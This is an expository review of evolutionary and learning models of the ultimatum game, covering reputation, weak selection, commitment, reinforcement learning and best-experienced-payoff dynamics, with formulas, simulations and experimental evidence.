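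When proposers can learn how a responder has behaved, refusing a low offer can raise her later earnings. If she refuses an offer of 10, she loses 10 now. If she accepts, any later proposer who hears of it and would have offered 40 offers 10 instead, and she loses 30. Refusing therefore pays if it has more than a one in three chance of preventing such a reduced offer.

The minigame requires no minimum amount of information, since any reduction in the offers to known accepters breaks the tie. Nowak and colleagues simulated the game with the full range of offers. Each of 100 players took each role about 50 times per generation, and a fixed share of the population heard about each accepted deal. Proposers offered the smaller of their usual offer and the lowest one they knew the responder had accepted. Occasionally they offered a little less, to test whether the responder would take it. When nobody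 heard about past deals, offers and thresholds stayed near zero. As the informed share rose, both gradually approached one half, with thresholds slightly lower.

More rounds per generation also raised offers. With 50 rounds, even if only 2% of players hear about each deal, a proposer will know about roughly one deal per responder by the end of a generation. This mechanism differs from fairness under repeated play with one partner because the proposer and responder never need to meet twice.

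Information makes offers rise in this model, but they stop at one half because of a restriction on the strategies. Nowak and colleagues require p + q to be at most 1, so that nobody demands more as responder than they would keep as proposer. They report that without this rule, a proposer who knows the responder's threshold perfectly has to match it, and offers climb to almost the whole sum.

### Weak selection and frequent mutation

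Reputation may not be necessary if players are bad enough at telling who is successful. Rand, Tarnita and colleagues (2013), in *Evolution of fairness in the one-shot anonymous Ultimatum Game*, simulated 100 players with no information about one another's past. At each step every player meets all the others in both roles and earns an average payoff π. One player, chosen at random, then gives up their strategy and copies somebody else. The chance of copying a particular player is proportional to

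exp(wπ)

where w is the strength of selection. Compare a player who earns 1 with one who earns 0.9. When w is 0.1, the richer player is only 1% more likely to attract the imitator. When w is 1, the difference is about 10%, and when w is 100, the richer player is some 22,000 times as likely. With probability u, the mutation rate, the player copies nobody and draws a new offer and threshold at random, each from the whole range between 0 and 1.

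Rand and colleagues ran this simulation for 100 million steps at each of many settings. Under very weak selection, average offers and thresholds were both near one half. Stronger selection lowered both, but thresholds fell faster, so players offered more than they demanded. Under very strong selection, both approached zero. At intermediate strengths, many combinations of selection strength w and mutation rate u gave average offers of 30–50% and thresholds of 20–35%, the ranges that Rand and colleagues take from experiments. At higher mutation rates, selection had to be stronger to produce averages in these ranges.

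Averages near one half could come from noise alone, since random numbers between 0 and 1 average one half. Rand and colleagues also looked at the most common strategy, because noise alone would not favour any particular strategy. Unless selection was too strong, that strategy had a threshold well above zero and an offer above the threshold.

They explain this by working out which strategy is most common as selection becomes very weak. If mutations are frequent, many strategies are present, and the best one is whichever earns the most on average against a random opponent. An offer of p is then accepted with probability p and leaves the proposer 1 − p, so the best offer is one half. The best threshold is zero, because refusing an offer only loses money.

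If mutations are rare, a new strategy either dies out or takes over before another appears. At most two strategies are ever present, and success depends on earning more than a single rival. Suppose one player offers and demands x, and the rival offers and demands y. When y is below x, only the first player's offer succeeds, which puts that player ahead by 1 − 2x. When y is above x, only the rival's offer succeeds, and the first player is behind by 1 − 2y, which is a lead if y exceeds one half. If y is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the average lead is

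2x − 3x²

which is largest at x = 1/3. Demanding more beats a larger number of rivals by a smaller margin, and the two effects balance at a third. Rand and colleagues find that one third remains the best offer and threshold even when players may choose the two separately.

For intermediate mutation rates, the most common offer is (1 + Nu)/(4 + 2Nu) and the most common threshold is 1/(2 + Nu), if Nu is above 1. Here N is the number of players and u is the mutation rate, so Nu is the average number of mutations in N steps. With 100 players and a mutation rate of 2%, Nu is 2.

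| Mutations per N steps (Nu) | Most common offer | Most common threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or fewer | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 37.5% | 25% |
| 4 | 42% | 17% |
| 8 | 45% | 10% |

The row for Nu = 2 closely resembles human play, but these formulas hold in the limit where payoffs barely affect copying and all strategies are almost equally common. The favoured strategy is therefore only slightly more common than the others, and the population does not settle on it. Rand and colleagues also acknowledge that their simulated offers vary more than human offers and sometimes exceed one half, which human offers almost never do.

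An experiment tested two predictions on 140 people recruited online, who played for 40 cents. If weak selection raises both offers and thresholds, people who find it hard to tell who is successful should offer and demand more. If mutation raises only offers, people surrounded by inconsistent behaviour should offer more without demanding more. Participants rated how clear it is who succeeds in their daily lives, and how accurate first impressions of other people are. The relationship between these ratings and how participants played fitted both predictions, and it held after controlling for age, sex, income, education and US residence.

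This is fairly weak support. The three significant effects had p-values between 0.016 and 0.031, and a question about first impressions is a loose proxy for a mutation rate. People who are unsure who succeeds may also differ in other ways that affect how they bargain.

### Can weak selection explain human play?

Akdeniz and van Veelen found that Rand and colleagues' random draws have the same upward bias as Gale and colleagues' noise. To remove most of this bias, they reran Rand and colleagues' model with mutations of at most ten percentage points in either direction.

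Average offers and thresholds both dropped, and selection had to be even weaker to raise them to human levels. Rand and colleagues had also tried small mutations and called the results qualitatively similar. The two accounts are compatible because offers still rise as selection weakens, but the settings that match human averages change considerably.

With small mutations, at least some of the generosity comes from the structure of the game. Thresholds vary, and a proposer who offers slightly more than the average threshold avoids losing a large share when an unusually demanding responder would have rejected a lower offer. Responders gain little by lowering thresholds that are already below most offers. At strong selection and a mutation rate of 10%, this produced a visible gap between offers and thresholds, whereas Rand and colleagues' random draws produced almost none.

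Akdeniz and van Veelen question whether matching human averages means much. Without selection, both averages are one half, and with strong selection they are close to zero, so a modeller who can choose the strength of selection can obtain any average in between. The match would be more impressive if the same settings also reproduced other features of human play.

When selection is very weak, the population doesn't settle on a fair split. In a simulation with selection strength w and mutation rate u both at 0.001, the 100 players nearly always shared almost the same strategy, but that strategy wandered across the whole range over time. Its average over the run was moderate. If separate human populations resemble separate moments in the simulation, people within a society should play alike and societies should differ greatly. Experiments find much more variation within populations, and much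 less between them, than the simulation would predict. Offers and acceptance thresholds (the lowest offers players would accept) also moved almost independently in the simulation, so the average offer was below the average threshold nearly half the time. In cross-cultural experiments, however, offers are related to what responders in the same society will accept.

A higher mutation rate keeps more variety in the population at any moment. If mutants draw their strategies at random, a higher rate also strengthens the upward bias, and at a rate of 100% nobody inherits a strategy. Mutations that only slightly change an inherited strategy avoid this problem, but even at a rate of 100% they leave the averages below one half, possibly far below it.

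Akdeniz and van Veelen's broader objection is that high thresholds are too common among people if refusing is never beneficial. To support this, they pooled eight experiments in which participants stated in advance what they would accept. More people had thresholds between 25% and 50% than below 25%.

They also looked at eleven experiments in which responders reacted to actual offers, to see whether selfish people making mistakes could produce the same behaviour. In a standard model of such mistakes, a responder accepts an offer of x with probability

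exp(λx)/(exp(λx) + 1)

where λ measures how well she responds to payoffs. The formula gives 50% for an offer of zero and more than 50% for any positive offer. In the experiments, people accepted offers of zero significantly less than half the time, and they refused a range of low positive offers more often than they accepted them. Mistakes by people who only want money would not produce that.

The argument about thresholds is stronger against models of very large populations than against Rand and colleagues' model. When only two strategies compete, a refusal can help by reducing the rival's payoff, and this is how Rand and colleagues get a most common threshold of one third. Their simulations also favour thresholds above zero. But the peak at one third describes a population over a long time, and when mutation is rare, the players at any given moment are nearly identical. An explanation based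 on weak selection can therefore answer the objection about the shape of the distribution, but the earlier objection about variation within populations still applies.

### Commitment as an alternative

Akdeniz and van Veelen prefer an explanation based on commitment, an idea they trace to Robert Frank and Thomas Schelling and develop in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* (2021). Refusing an offer costs the responder money, but proposers will make better offers to a responder they expect to refuse low ones. Anger at a low offer could make that expectation credible. On this view, the reputation in Nowak and colleagues' model is one of several ways for proposers to recognise a committed responder.

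To test the idea, Akdeniz and van Veelen built a version in which proposers see a responder's threshold with a fixed probability. They did not specify how proposers come to see it. Players inherit a usual offer, a threshold, and the most they will give to a responder whose threshold they can see. Mutations are small, and offers and thresholds can add up to more than 1.

When proposers never see thresholds, the model reduces to Rand and colleagues' model with small mutations. As the probability of seeing them rises, responders' thresholds rise too, because responders with high thresholds gain from the proposers who can see them. Usual offers also increase, since even proposers who can't see a threshold now face a more demanding population. If proposers always see the threshold, responders hold all the bargaining power. A partial and unreliable link between a responder's threshold and the offers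 she gets is enough to raise offers across the population.

Akdeniz and van Veelen cite experiments that suggest such a link exists. Fehr and Fischbacher found that responders set higher thresholds when future proposers could see their record. In a study by van Leeuwen and colleagues, participants looked at photographs taken before a game and guessed better than chance who later refused an unfair offer.

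Other findings show that refusals depend on what the proposer did, as they should if refusal is a threat meant to influence proposers. Blount found that people reject unequal offers less often when a computer generates them. Falk and colleagues found that people reject an unequal split less often when the proposer's only alternative was even more unequal. If people rejected offers only from a fixed dislike of inequality, neither condition would make a difference. But these results also fit a simpler account in which people punish bad intentions, whatever the origin of that habit.

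Akdeniz and van Veelen consider whether fairness norms might have spread because they benefit groups. In an experiment by Kagel and colleagues, players divided chips that were worth three times as much to one side as to the other. Under a norm that benefited the group, players would give more chips to whoever valued them more, but they did the opposite. Yamagishi and colleagues found that some responders refuse even when this costs the proposer nothing and only increases inequality. This is evidence against inequality aversion, but it also fits poorly with commitment, because such a refusal does not threaten the proposer's income.

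The main gap in the commitment account is that responders can fake commitment. A responder who seems certain to refuse unfair offers but accepts whatever she gets does better than one who really would refuse. If such fakers spread, signs of commitment no longer predict refusal, and proposers stop responding to them. Akdeniz and van Veelen acknowledge this and expect an endless contest between proposers, committed responders and fakers. They suggest setting the problem aside for the moment because people evidently do refuse unfair offers, which comes close to using the behaviour as evidence for its own explanation.

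Akdeniz and van Veelen's model also takes as given how often proposers can see a responder's threshold, although responders with low thresholds have an incentive to hide them. The model does not explain why thresholds rarely exceed one half. Akdeniz and van Veelen suspect that moving first makes it easier for proposers to commit, but the model does not include this. Proposers who can choose their partners would also avoid responders with high thresholds. The 2023 published version of their paper claims only that the data do not rule out explanations based on commitment.

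Some rival explanations do not rely on commitment. Schank and Miller (2026), in a paper also called *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, agree that weak selection and high mutation rates cannot explain all the human data. They simulate populations divided into groups, where agents must accumulate resources to reproduce and then wait before reproducing again. Generous offers, well above the minimum responders would accept, evolved reliably only when the model included both groups and waiting times. Their proposal concerns human ancestry, and the waiting times have no obvious counterpart in a population that learns by imitation.

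### Offers to a group

Santos, Pacheco and colleagues (2019), in *Evolution of Collective Fairness in Hybrid Populations of Humans and Agents*, studied a group version of the ultimatum game in which one player makes an offer to all the others. If enough of them accept, they divide the offer equally and the proposer keeps the rest. Otherwise everyone gets nothing.

In an online experiment, 400 people each stated an offer and a threshold, with 100 in each of four conditions. Groups had five or ten members, and an offer needed approval from either one responder or all responders.

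| Group size | Approvals needed | Average offer | Average threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 27.9% | 17.9% |
| 5 | 4 | 32.8% | 21.8% |
| 10 | 1 | 26.5% | 20.2% |
| 10 | 9 | 35.4% | 23.4% |

People offered more when everyone had to agree, which makes sense for a self-interested proposer who can no longer rely on the least demanding responder. Thresholds rose significantly only in groups of five. The higher offers, which Santos and colleagues describe as fairer, are still far from an even division. In a group of ten, an even division would require an offer of 90%, whereas an offer of 35.4% gives each responder about 4% and leaves the proposer almost 65%.

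Santos and colleagues then modelled a population of 100 imitators who played in groups of ten. The players used the minimal, generous and firm strategies from Nowak and colleagues' minigame, with offers of 10% and 60% to the whole group. When few approvals were needed, nearly everyone adopted the minimal strategy. Firm and generous players became much more common only when eight or nine of the nine responders had to approve, because one or two firm responders could then block a low offer.

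The last step was to add artificial agents that always play firm and never learn. With five approvals required, almost the whole population was minimal without these agents. When ten of the 100 players were fixed firm agents, more than 80% of the population played firm in the long run. The agents give others a strategy to copy. They also make low offers fail more often, so minimal players earn less and are copied less often. With enough fixed agents, the stable state in which nearly everyone is minimal disappears.

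This result is about simulated imitators, not about how people respond to machines, because the experiment involved no artificial agents. Random experimentation also favours high offers in this model because two of its three strategies make them, which is the kind of bias that Akdeniz and van Veelen criticise.

The added agents' behaviour matters as well as their number. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* returns to the two-player game and compares unconditionally fair agents with agents that adapt their behaviour to enforce fairness. The adaptive agents sustained fair outcomes while making up a substantially smaller share of the population, especially when selection was strong.

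## Reinforcement learning fitted to human players

Imitators need to see what other players do, but in many laboratory experiments on the ultimatum game, people see only the results of their own games. They can learn from results only through their own payoffs. Roth and Erev (1995), in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, built a simple model of such learners and set its starting behavior to match how people in four countries had first played. The model gave the simulated players no preference for fairness, yet after a thousand rounds their average offers were still between 40% and 50%.

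This goes a long way towards explaining proposers. It explains much less about responders, because the model takes their initial refusals from human data.

### Adding up payoffs

Each player has a propensity for every strategy, which is a positive number. The probability of choosing a strategy is its propensity divided by the sum of that player's propensities. If a player uses strategy k in round t and earns x, then

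aₖ(t + 1) = aₖ(t) + x

where aₖ is the propensity of strategy k. The player's other propensities stay the same.

Take the minigame with offers of 5 and 1 out of 10, and give both players a propensity of 5 for each of their two strategies. Three rounds might go like this:

| Round | What happens | Proposer: offer 5, offer 1 | Responder: accept any offer, refuse 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
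| 1 | Proposer offers 1, responder refuses | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| 2 | Proposer offers 5 to a responder who would have refused 1 | 10, 5 | 5, 10 |
| 3 | Proposer offers 1, responder accepts | 10, 14 | 6, 10 |

Nobody earns anything in round 1, so nobody learns anything, because the rule doesn't punish failure. A losing strategy becomes less likely only when another strategy earns a payoff. In round 2 the responder accepts an offer that she would have accepted with either threshold, but the payoff reinforces only the one she was using. By chance that was the higher threshold, so she is now twice as likely to refuse a low offer as to accept one.

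In round 3 the responder tries the lower threshold and accepts a low offer, which gives the proposer 9 and her 1. Because his payoff is larger, the proposer's chance of making a low offer rises from 33% to 58%, while the responder's chance of accepting one rises only from 33% to 37.5%.

Roth and Erev chose this rule because it fits psychologists' findings that people and animals repeat what has paid off and learn more slowly as they gain practice. In round 2, a payoff of 5 raised the proposer's probability of offering 5 by 17 percentage points. If his propensities had been 500 and 500, the same payoff would have raised it by a quarter of a percentage point.

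### Why proposers learn first

Suppose that every responder accepts an offer of 4 but only one in five accepts an offer of 1. A proposer earns 6 by offering 4 and an average of 1.8 by offering 1, so the higher offer earns 4.2 more per game. A responder gains only 1 by accepting the low offer instead of refusing it. If a quarter of offers are that low, a responder who accepts them earns an average of 0.25 more per game than one who refuses them, about a seventeenth of the proposer's gain from making the higher offer.

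Proposers therefore stop making very low offers before responders learn to accept them. Once low offers are rare, responders have even less reason to change, and their learning has slowed anyway. Gale and colleagues also rely on the low cost of refusing, but their model needs noise to keep replenishing the responders who refuse low offers. Here those responders can last a long time without noise, because responders learn so slowly.

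### Starting from random behaviour

In their simulations, Roth and Erev let proposers offer any whole number from 1 to 9 out of 10, and responders set a minimum acceptable offer from the same range. They tried three versions of the rule. The cutoff version permanently drops a strategy once its probability falls below 1%. The experimentation version gives 5% or 10% of each payoff to neighbouring strategies. At 5%, a proposer who offers 3 and earns 7 adds 6.65 to his propensity for offering 3, and 0.175 each to those for offering 2 and 4. The last version combines experimentation with forgetting, which shrinks every propensity by 0.1% after each round, so old payoffs fade and learning doesn't keep slowing down.

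In each simulation, one proposer and one responder started from random propensities and played each other 100,000 times. For each offer, the table shows how many of 100 simulations ended with that offer as the most common.

| Most common offer, out of 10 | Cutoff | Experimentation with forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 12 |
| 2 | 17 | 80 |
| 3 | 19 | 8 |
| 4 | 23 | 0 |
| 5 | 18 | 0 |
| 6 or more | 18 | 0 |

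Experimentation without forgetting gave results much like those in the cutoff column. In these versions, a pair can settle on almost any offer, and nearly a fifth of the cutoff pairs settled on offers above half, which people hardly ever make. Some pairs didn't reach an equilibrium. In one simulation, the responder would have accepted 2, but the proposer always offered 3 because it had stopped offering 2 before the responder learned to accept it.

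When learners forget old payoffs, the small losses from refusing eventually affect their behavior, because accumulated payoffs no longer outweigh those losses. Roth and Erev ran five simulations of this version for a million rounds, and play settled on the minimal offer in all five.

However, the three versions barely differed in the first few thousand rounds. Roth and Erev think this medium run is what matters in practice, and they point out that none of the annual labour markets Roth had studied went more than fifty years without a substantial change in the rules or the environment. Fifty rounds is a very short time in this model. A slow learner's high offers and a permanent habit of high offers therefore look the same in any experiment of realistic length.

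### Starting from human behaviour

The human data came from an experiment that Roth had run with Prasnikar, Okuno-Fujiwara and Zamir in Israel, Japan, Slovenia and the United States. Participants kept the same role for ten rounds and met a new opponent each time. In the first round, the most common offer was half in all four countries. By the tenth, it was still half in Slovenia and the United States, but it had fallen to 40% in Israel, and the most common offers in Japan were 40% and 45%.

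Roth and Erev estimated the initial propensities from the first two rounds in each country. They then simulated ten proposers and ten responders who kept changing partners, as the participants had. These are the average offers in 100 simulations of the cutoff version, next to the human results:

| Country | Most common human offer, round 10 | Model, round 10 | Model, round 100 | Model, round 1,000 |
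|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 4 | 4.53 | 4.37 | 4.17 |
| Japan | 4 and 4.5 | 4.87 | 4.83 | 4.71 |
| United States | 5 | 4.91 | 4.75 | 4.55 |
| Slovenia | 5 | 5.00 | 4.99 | 4.88 |

The most common offer typically moved from 5 to 4 by about the fourth round in the Israeli simulations, but typically stayed at 5 for all thousand rounds in the Slovenian ones. A single learning rule, starting from the initial differences between the two countries, thus reproduces how those differences grew.

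This comes from the initial data. In Israel, responders refused about 8% of offers of 5 and the same share of offers of 4, after a small correction for irregularities. Proposers therefore earned 4.6 on average by offering 5 and 5.5 by offering 4. Slovenian proposers would also have earned more by offering 4, but they began by offering 5 three times as often as 4, so most of their early payoffs came from even splits.

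The Japanese data fit less well. Japanese participants lowered their offers, but the most common offer fell below 5 by round 10 in no more than 16% of simulations in any version. Japanese responders initially refused 17% of offers of 5 and 31% of offers of 4, so either offer earned the proposer about 4.15 on average. A player who learns only from payoffs therefore has no reason to move from one to the other.

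### Games in which the same learners reach the extreme

A model in which players barely learned would also keep offers near an even split. Roth and Erev therefore tested the same rule on two other games whose subgame-perfect equilibria are equally lopsided, but where people's play does approach the equilibrium.

In the market game, about nine buyers bid for one object that is worth the same to each of them, and the seller may accept or refuse the highest bid. The equilibrium gives the seller almost everything. By the tenth round of the experiment, between nearly 40% and over 70% of bids were at the highest feasible prices, depending on the country. In every simulation, the highest possible price prevailed by round 100, regardless of where the buyers started. A buyer who bids low loses to another buyer, so no buyer earns enough from low bids to keep making them.

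The other game was Best Shot, in which either player can pay for the public good. If the first player contributes nothing and the second pays, the first earns $3.70 and the second $0.42. A first player who gives in to the second's threat not to pay earns at most $0.42, whereas a proposer in the ultimatum game who gives in to a responder still keeps half the pie. First players therefore learn to contribute nothing even when few second players are willing to pay.

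When participants knew everyone's payoffs, every first player in the experiment had learned this by the tenth round, and the simulated first players chose it about 80% of the time. When participants knew only their own payoffs, both people and simulated players learned more slowly. Since the learning rule ignores other players' payoffs, Roth and Erev suggest that knowing those payoffs mainly changes how people play at the beginning.

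### What people learn with practice

If refusals persist because they cost responders little, larger sums should make responders more willing to accept. In *Learning in High Stakes Ultimatum Games*, Slonim and Roth (1998) tested this in Slovakia, where they could afford to offer large sums relative to wages. Pairs divided 60, 300 or 1,500 crowns, worth about 2.5, 12.5 and 62.5 hours of pay. As in the four-country experiment, players kept their roles for ten rounds and faced a new opponent in each.

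| Sum to divide | Responders | All offers refused | Offers below half refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 crowns | 24 | 17.1% | 25.6% |
| 300 crowns | 33 | 12.1% | 16.0% |
| 1,500 crowns | 25 | 8.8% | 13.6% |

Slonim and Roth found that responders refused significantly less often at the two higher stakes than at the lowest, after controlling for offer size. The difference was particularly clear for offers of 35–39.5%, of which responders refused 11 of 27 at the lowest stakes, 3 of 31 at the middle stakes and none of 13 at the highest.

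First-round play alone showed no significant effect of stakes, as in earlier one-shot experiments. But most offers are close to half, and almost everyone accepts those at any stakes, so a single round gives little information. Slonim and Roth calculated that an experiment of their size would detect the difference from first-round data less than one time in twenty. Earlier failures to find an effect are therefore weak evidence that stakes don't matter.

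Among proposers who began by offering at least 35%, average offers fell over the ten rounds at the two higher stakes and didn't change at the lowest. When Slonim and Roth ran the reinforcement model on their data, simulated offers moved in the same directions as human ones, though more slowly. They also ran the model with proposers and responders from different games. Whichever proposers they used, offers fell against responders from the higher-stakes games and rose against those from the lowest-stakes games. Proposers seem to have learned how small a share responders would accept, and responders accepted smaller shares at higher stakes.

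Responders showed no significant trend over the ten rounds at any stake level. Slow learning and a fixed preference for refusing low offers both predict almost exactly this result. Experimenters can tell the two apart only if responders see low offers often enough to learn from them. In experiments that produce many low offers, responders do learn to accept them, but only when enough money is at stake.

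Cooper, Feltovich and colleagues (2003), in *Relative versus Absolute Speed of Adjustment in Strategic Environments*, tested the difference in speed directly by varying how much experience proposers and responders accumulated. If responders stay demanding only because proposers adapt first, responders given relatively more experience should show some learning of their own. Responders did learn in the predicted direction. This is good evidence that the mechanism operates in people, though not that it accounts for all refusals.

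Which side gives way first determines the course of play. If responders concede first, proposers have no need to offer more, as Avrahami, Güth and colleagues (2010) point out in *Learning (Not) To Yield*. They studied repeated games between changing partners, with and without feedback about the whole population, and found that players' regrets about earlier rounds predicted how play developed. Regret can make a proposer lower an offer that a responder has just accepted, even though the deal paid him well, whereas the reinforcement rule makes him more likely to repeat the offer.

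### Is slow learning enough?

Payoff learning largely explains how proposers behave. It can keep their offers at 40–50%, because human rejection rates make such offers profitable, and it explains why offers fall when rejections become rarer.

Responders' behavior is harder to explain. In the Slovak experiment, three responders playing for the highest stakes each gave up 600 crowns, or about 25 hours' wages, by rejecting an offer of 40%. It is hard to believe they hadn't yet learned that accepting would earn them more than refusing. Still larger sums do seem to prevent most refusals. Andersen and colleagues saw only one refusal among 24 responders in their highest-stakes condition, although proposers there offered smaller shares. That is compatible with slow learners responding to larger differences in payoff, but also with people who care about fairness and will give up only a limited amount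 of money for it.

A more serious problem for reinforcement learning is that responders refuse low offers more often as they gain experience. In *The dynamics of responder behavior in ultimatum games*, Cooper and Dutcher (2011) pooled data from seven papers on repeated play with changing partners. They also found that experienced responders accept high offers more often, and that a responder is less likely to accept a given offer if the previous one was larger. Reinforcement can strengthen a demanding threshold by luck, as in round 2 of the example above, but it gives responders no general reason to become more demanding towards low offers. Cooper and Dutcher conclude that reciprocity, a preference for returning kindness and punishing unkindness, fits the data better than adaptive learning.

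In *Adaptive Learning versus Punishment in Ultimatum Bargaining*, Abbink, Bolton and Sadrieh (2001) used different versions of the game to compare learning and punishment. An earlier paper on the project by Abbink and colleagues reported patterns that learning alone could not explain but that were consistent with a wish to punish. First-round play also differed systematically between versions, and those differences carried over into later rounds.

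Roth and Erev's simulated players start from human offers and refusals. When the same learners start at random, their splits end up spread across the whole range. The learning rule can explain why proposers who begin near an even split stay there, but not why people begin there or why so many responders refuse low offers before any practice. A preference for fairness would explain both. A habit from everyday bargaining might too, but a habit that only costs money should weaken with practice, and in the pooled data refusals of low offers became more common.

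## Players who try each option a few times

Roth and Erev's learners add up everything they have earned. A newcomer has no such history, and may try each option once or twice and keep whichever earned the most. Osborne and Rubinstein (1998), in *Games with Procedurally Rational Players*, compare this to somebody new in town who tries each route to work and then sticks with the one that went best, though a baseball game may have jammed the best road that day. They think people may learn to bargain in the same way, so that somebody who happened to win when tough and lose when soft will conclude that being tough works better.

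In the ultimatum minigame, this kind of mistake can sustain high offers without reputation or random errors, depending on how many times players try each option. If they try each option once, every population ends up with low offers that everybody accepts. If they try each one twice, more than half of offers can stay high.

### The rule and its equations

Sethi (2000), in *Stability of Equilibria in Games with Procedurally Rational Players*, turned Osborne and Rubinstein's idea into a process that unfolds over time, now known as the best experienced payoff dynamic. Every so often, a player tests each of his options k times, each time against a new random opponent. He then uses the option with the highest average payoff until he next tests them.

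As in the replicator equations for the minigame, x is the share of proposers who make the high offer and y the share of responders who would accept the low one. Then

dx/dt = (probability that the high offer tests better) − x

dy/dt = (probability that accepting tests better) − y

The first term is the inflow of players who adopt the option, and the second is the outflow of players who were using it and are now reconsidering. A rare option can spread quickly here because players test it whether or not anyone else uses it.

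Lahkar and Mahanta (2025) calculated these probabilities in *The Best Experienced Payoff Dynamic in the Ultimatum Minigame* for a pie of size a > 2, a high offer of a/2 and a low offer of 1. In their model, if two options test equally well, proposers make the low offer and responders accept it.

### One try of each option

A high offer always leaves the proposer a/2. A low offer earns him a − 1, which is more, if the responder he tries it on accepts, and nothing if she refuses. He therefore chooses the high offer only after a refusal, which has probability 1 − y:

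dx/dt = 1 − y − x

A responder chooses to refuse only if she meets a high offer while testing refusal and a low one while testing acceptance. That has probability x(1 − x), so

dy/dt = 1 − x(1 − x) − y

When neither share is changing, the first equation implies that high offers are as common as refusers. The second implies that the share of refusers is x(1 − x), which is smaller than x unless x is zero. Both conditions can hold only when all offers are low and all responders accept, and Lahkar and Mahanta show that every population ends in that state. Change is slow near the end, and the equations imply that about 2% of offers are still high after the average player has reconsidered 100 times.

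Osborne and Rubinstein had already found that trying each option once leads to the subgame-perfect outcome in games with this structure, even if players toss a coin to break ties. They also give a bargaining example with more than two prices, equivalent to offers of 1, 2 or 3 from a pie of 4. A proposer settles on 3 only if a responder turned down his trial offer of 2, and only responders with a threshold of 3 do that, so offers of 3 can't be more common than thresholds of 3. But a responder settles on a threshold of 3 only if she received an offer of 3 while trying it, and even then a lower threshold may have done just as well. Thresholds of 3 must therefore be rarer than offers of 3, if there are any. Both conditions can hold only if offers and thresholds of 3 have died out. The same argument then eliminates offers and thresholds of 2, and it works for any finite number of offers.

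### Two tries

With two tests, a low offer averages a − 1 if both responders accept and (a − 1)/2 if only one does. The second figure is below a/2, so a single refusal is enough to put the proposer off:

dx/dt = 1 − y² − x

The size of the pie matters for responders. Suppose a responder, with a pie of 10, first tries accepting every offer and gets two low ones that average 1. She then tries refusing low offers and happens to get one offer of 5, which she accepts, and one of 1, which she refuses. Her average is now 2.5, so she settles on refusing low offers. She credits the 5 to this strategy, although she would also have received it by accepting every offer.

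When a is above 4, refusing tests better whenever she meets more high offers while testing it than while testing acceptance. The probability of this is

R = 2x(1 − x)³ + x²(1 − x²)

The first term covers one high offer while refusing and none while accepting. The second covers two while refusing and at most one while accepting. The responders' equation is then

dy/dt = 1 − R − y

Lahkar and Mahanta find two rest points. One is the minimal outcome. At the other, x = 0.5268 and y = 0.6879, so about 53% of offers are high and 69% of responders would accept a low one. Almost every starting point leads to this second state. Substitution confirms that it is a rest point. When x = 0.5268, the two terms of R are 0.112 and 0.200, and subtracting both from 1 gives 0.688, which matches y. When y = 0.6879, 1 − y² = 0.527, which matches x.

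Low offers are unstable here because a few high offers lead more responders to refuse low ones, and those refusals lead more proposers to offer more. Suppose 1% of offers are high. A responder who tests refusal twice has about a 2% chance of meeting a high offer, so about 2% of the responders who reconsider become refusers. If 2% of responders refuse, a proposer who tests the low offer twice has about a 4% chance of meeting a refuser. With a single try, neither chance doubles, and the small corrections all work against high offers.

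If a is 4 or less, a responder who gets one high offer in two tests of refusal averages at most 1, which is no better than accepting two low offers. Refusing then does better only if the responder gets two high offers while refusing and at most one while accepting, which happens with probability x²(1 − x²). This is too rare to sustain refusals, and every population ends at the minimum.

The state with 53% high offers is not a Nash equilibrium. With a pie of 10, a low offer earns an average of 0.69 × 9, or about 6.2, while a high offer earns 5. Responders who refuse low offers lose a unit each time they meet one. Proposers who make high offers and responders who refuse low ones would therefore do better by switching. Sandholm, Izquierdo and Izquierdo (2019), in *Best experienced payoff dynamics and cooperation in the centipede game*, point out that at a mixed rest point of this kind individuals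 keep changing strategies while the share using each strategy stays constant. Here, about half of the proposers and 43% of the responders who reconsider switch. Some switch to the inferior option because they test each option against different opponents, and the inferior one sometimes earns more in the test.

The tie-breaking rule reduces the share of high offers. If responders tossed a coin whenever the two options tested equally well, the same equations would settle at about 61% high offers and 62% accepters.

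### Larger samples

When players try each option three times and the pie is larger than 4, a single refusal no longer makes the low offer look worse than an even split, because two acceptances out of three still average more than a/2. A few scattered refusers then have almost no effect on proposers, and the minimal outcome becomes stable.

Lahkar and Mahanta use a test from Arigapudi, Heller and Milchtaich (2020), *Instability of Defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma Under Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics*. When players try each option k times, with k at least 2, the minimal outcome unravels only if two conditions hold. One refusal in k tests must make the low offer look worse than the high one, and one high offer in k tests of refusal must make refusing look better than accepting. With three tries, the first condition requires a pie below 4 and the second a pie above 6. No pie satisfies both,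 so the minimal outcome does not unravel. The gap between the two thresholds widens with more tries.

High offers can still survive if there are enough of them at the start. With three tries and a pie above 6, there is a second stable state with about 21% high offers. Between the two stable states is an unstable point, where about 7% of offers are high and 17% of responders refuse low ones. From there a population can move to either stable state. With a pie of 6 or less, every population ends at the minimum offer.

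Lahkar and Mahanta report similar stable states for four and five tries, as long as the pie is more than twice the number of tries. The shares in the last two rows below come from solving the corresponding equations.

| Tries of each option | Pie must exceed | High offers | Responders who accept low offers | Starting points that lead there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 100% | all |
| 2 | 4 | 53% | 69% | almost all |
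| 3 | 6 | 21% | 70% | some |
| 4 | 8 | 46% | 64% | some |
| 5 | 10 | 24% | 65% | some |

The share of high offers jumps up and down as the number of tries changes because that number affects how proposers judge a low offer. Proposers who try a low offer two or four times judge it bad if at least half of the responders refuse it, but those who try it three or five times do so only if more than half refuse.

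For any given pie, the state with high offers disappears if players try each option enough times. With a pie of 10, it exists for two, three or four tries but not for five. In some other games, sampling mistakes persist with many more tries. In the centipede game, two players take turns to stop or pass, and passing slightly lowers the player's own payoff but raises the partner's by more. Sandholm and colleagues simulated a version with four moves and found substantial cooperation even when players tested each strategy 200 times.

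### Do people learn like this?

Arigapudi and colleagues argue that two or three tries is realistic for the laboratory, since sessions are short and every test of a bad option costs money. Some evidence comes from the prisoner's dilemma, where the rule leads everybody to defect after one try. With two or three tries, it predicts that between 24% and 33% of players cooperate, as long as the loss from cooperating with a defector isn't too large. The average in 29 laboratory sessions of the one-shot game was 37%. The rule also correctly implies that cooperation should fall as the loss from being exploited grows, but hardly respond to the temptation to defect. The mechanism is the same as in the minigame, because when the stakes of cooperating are small enough, R is also the probability that cooperation does better in the tests.

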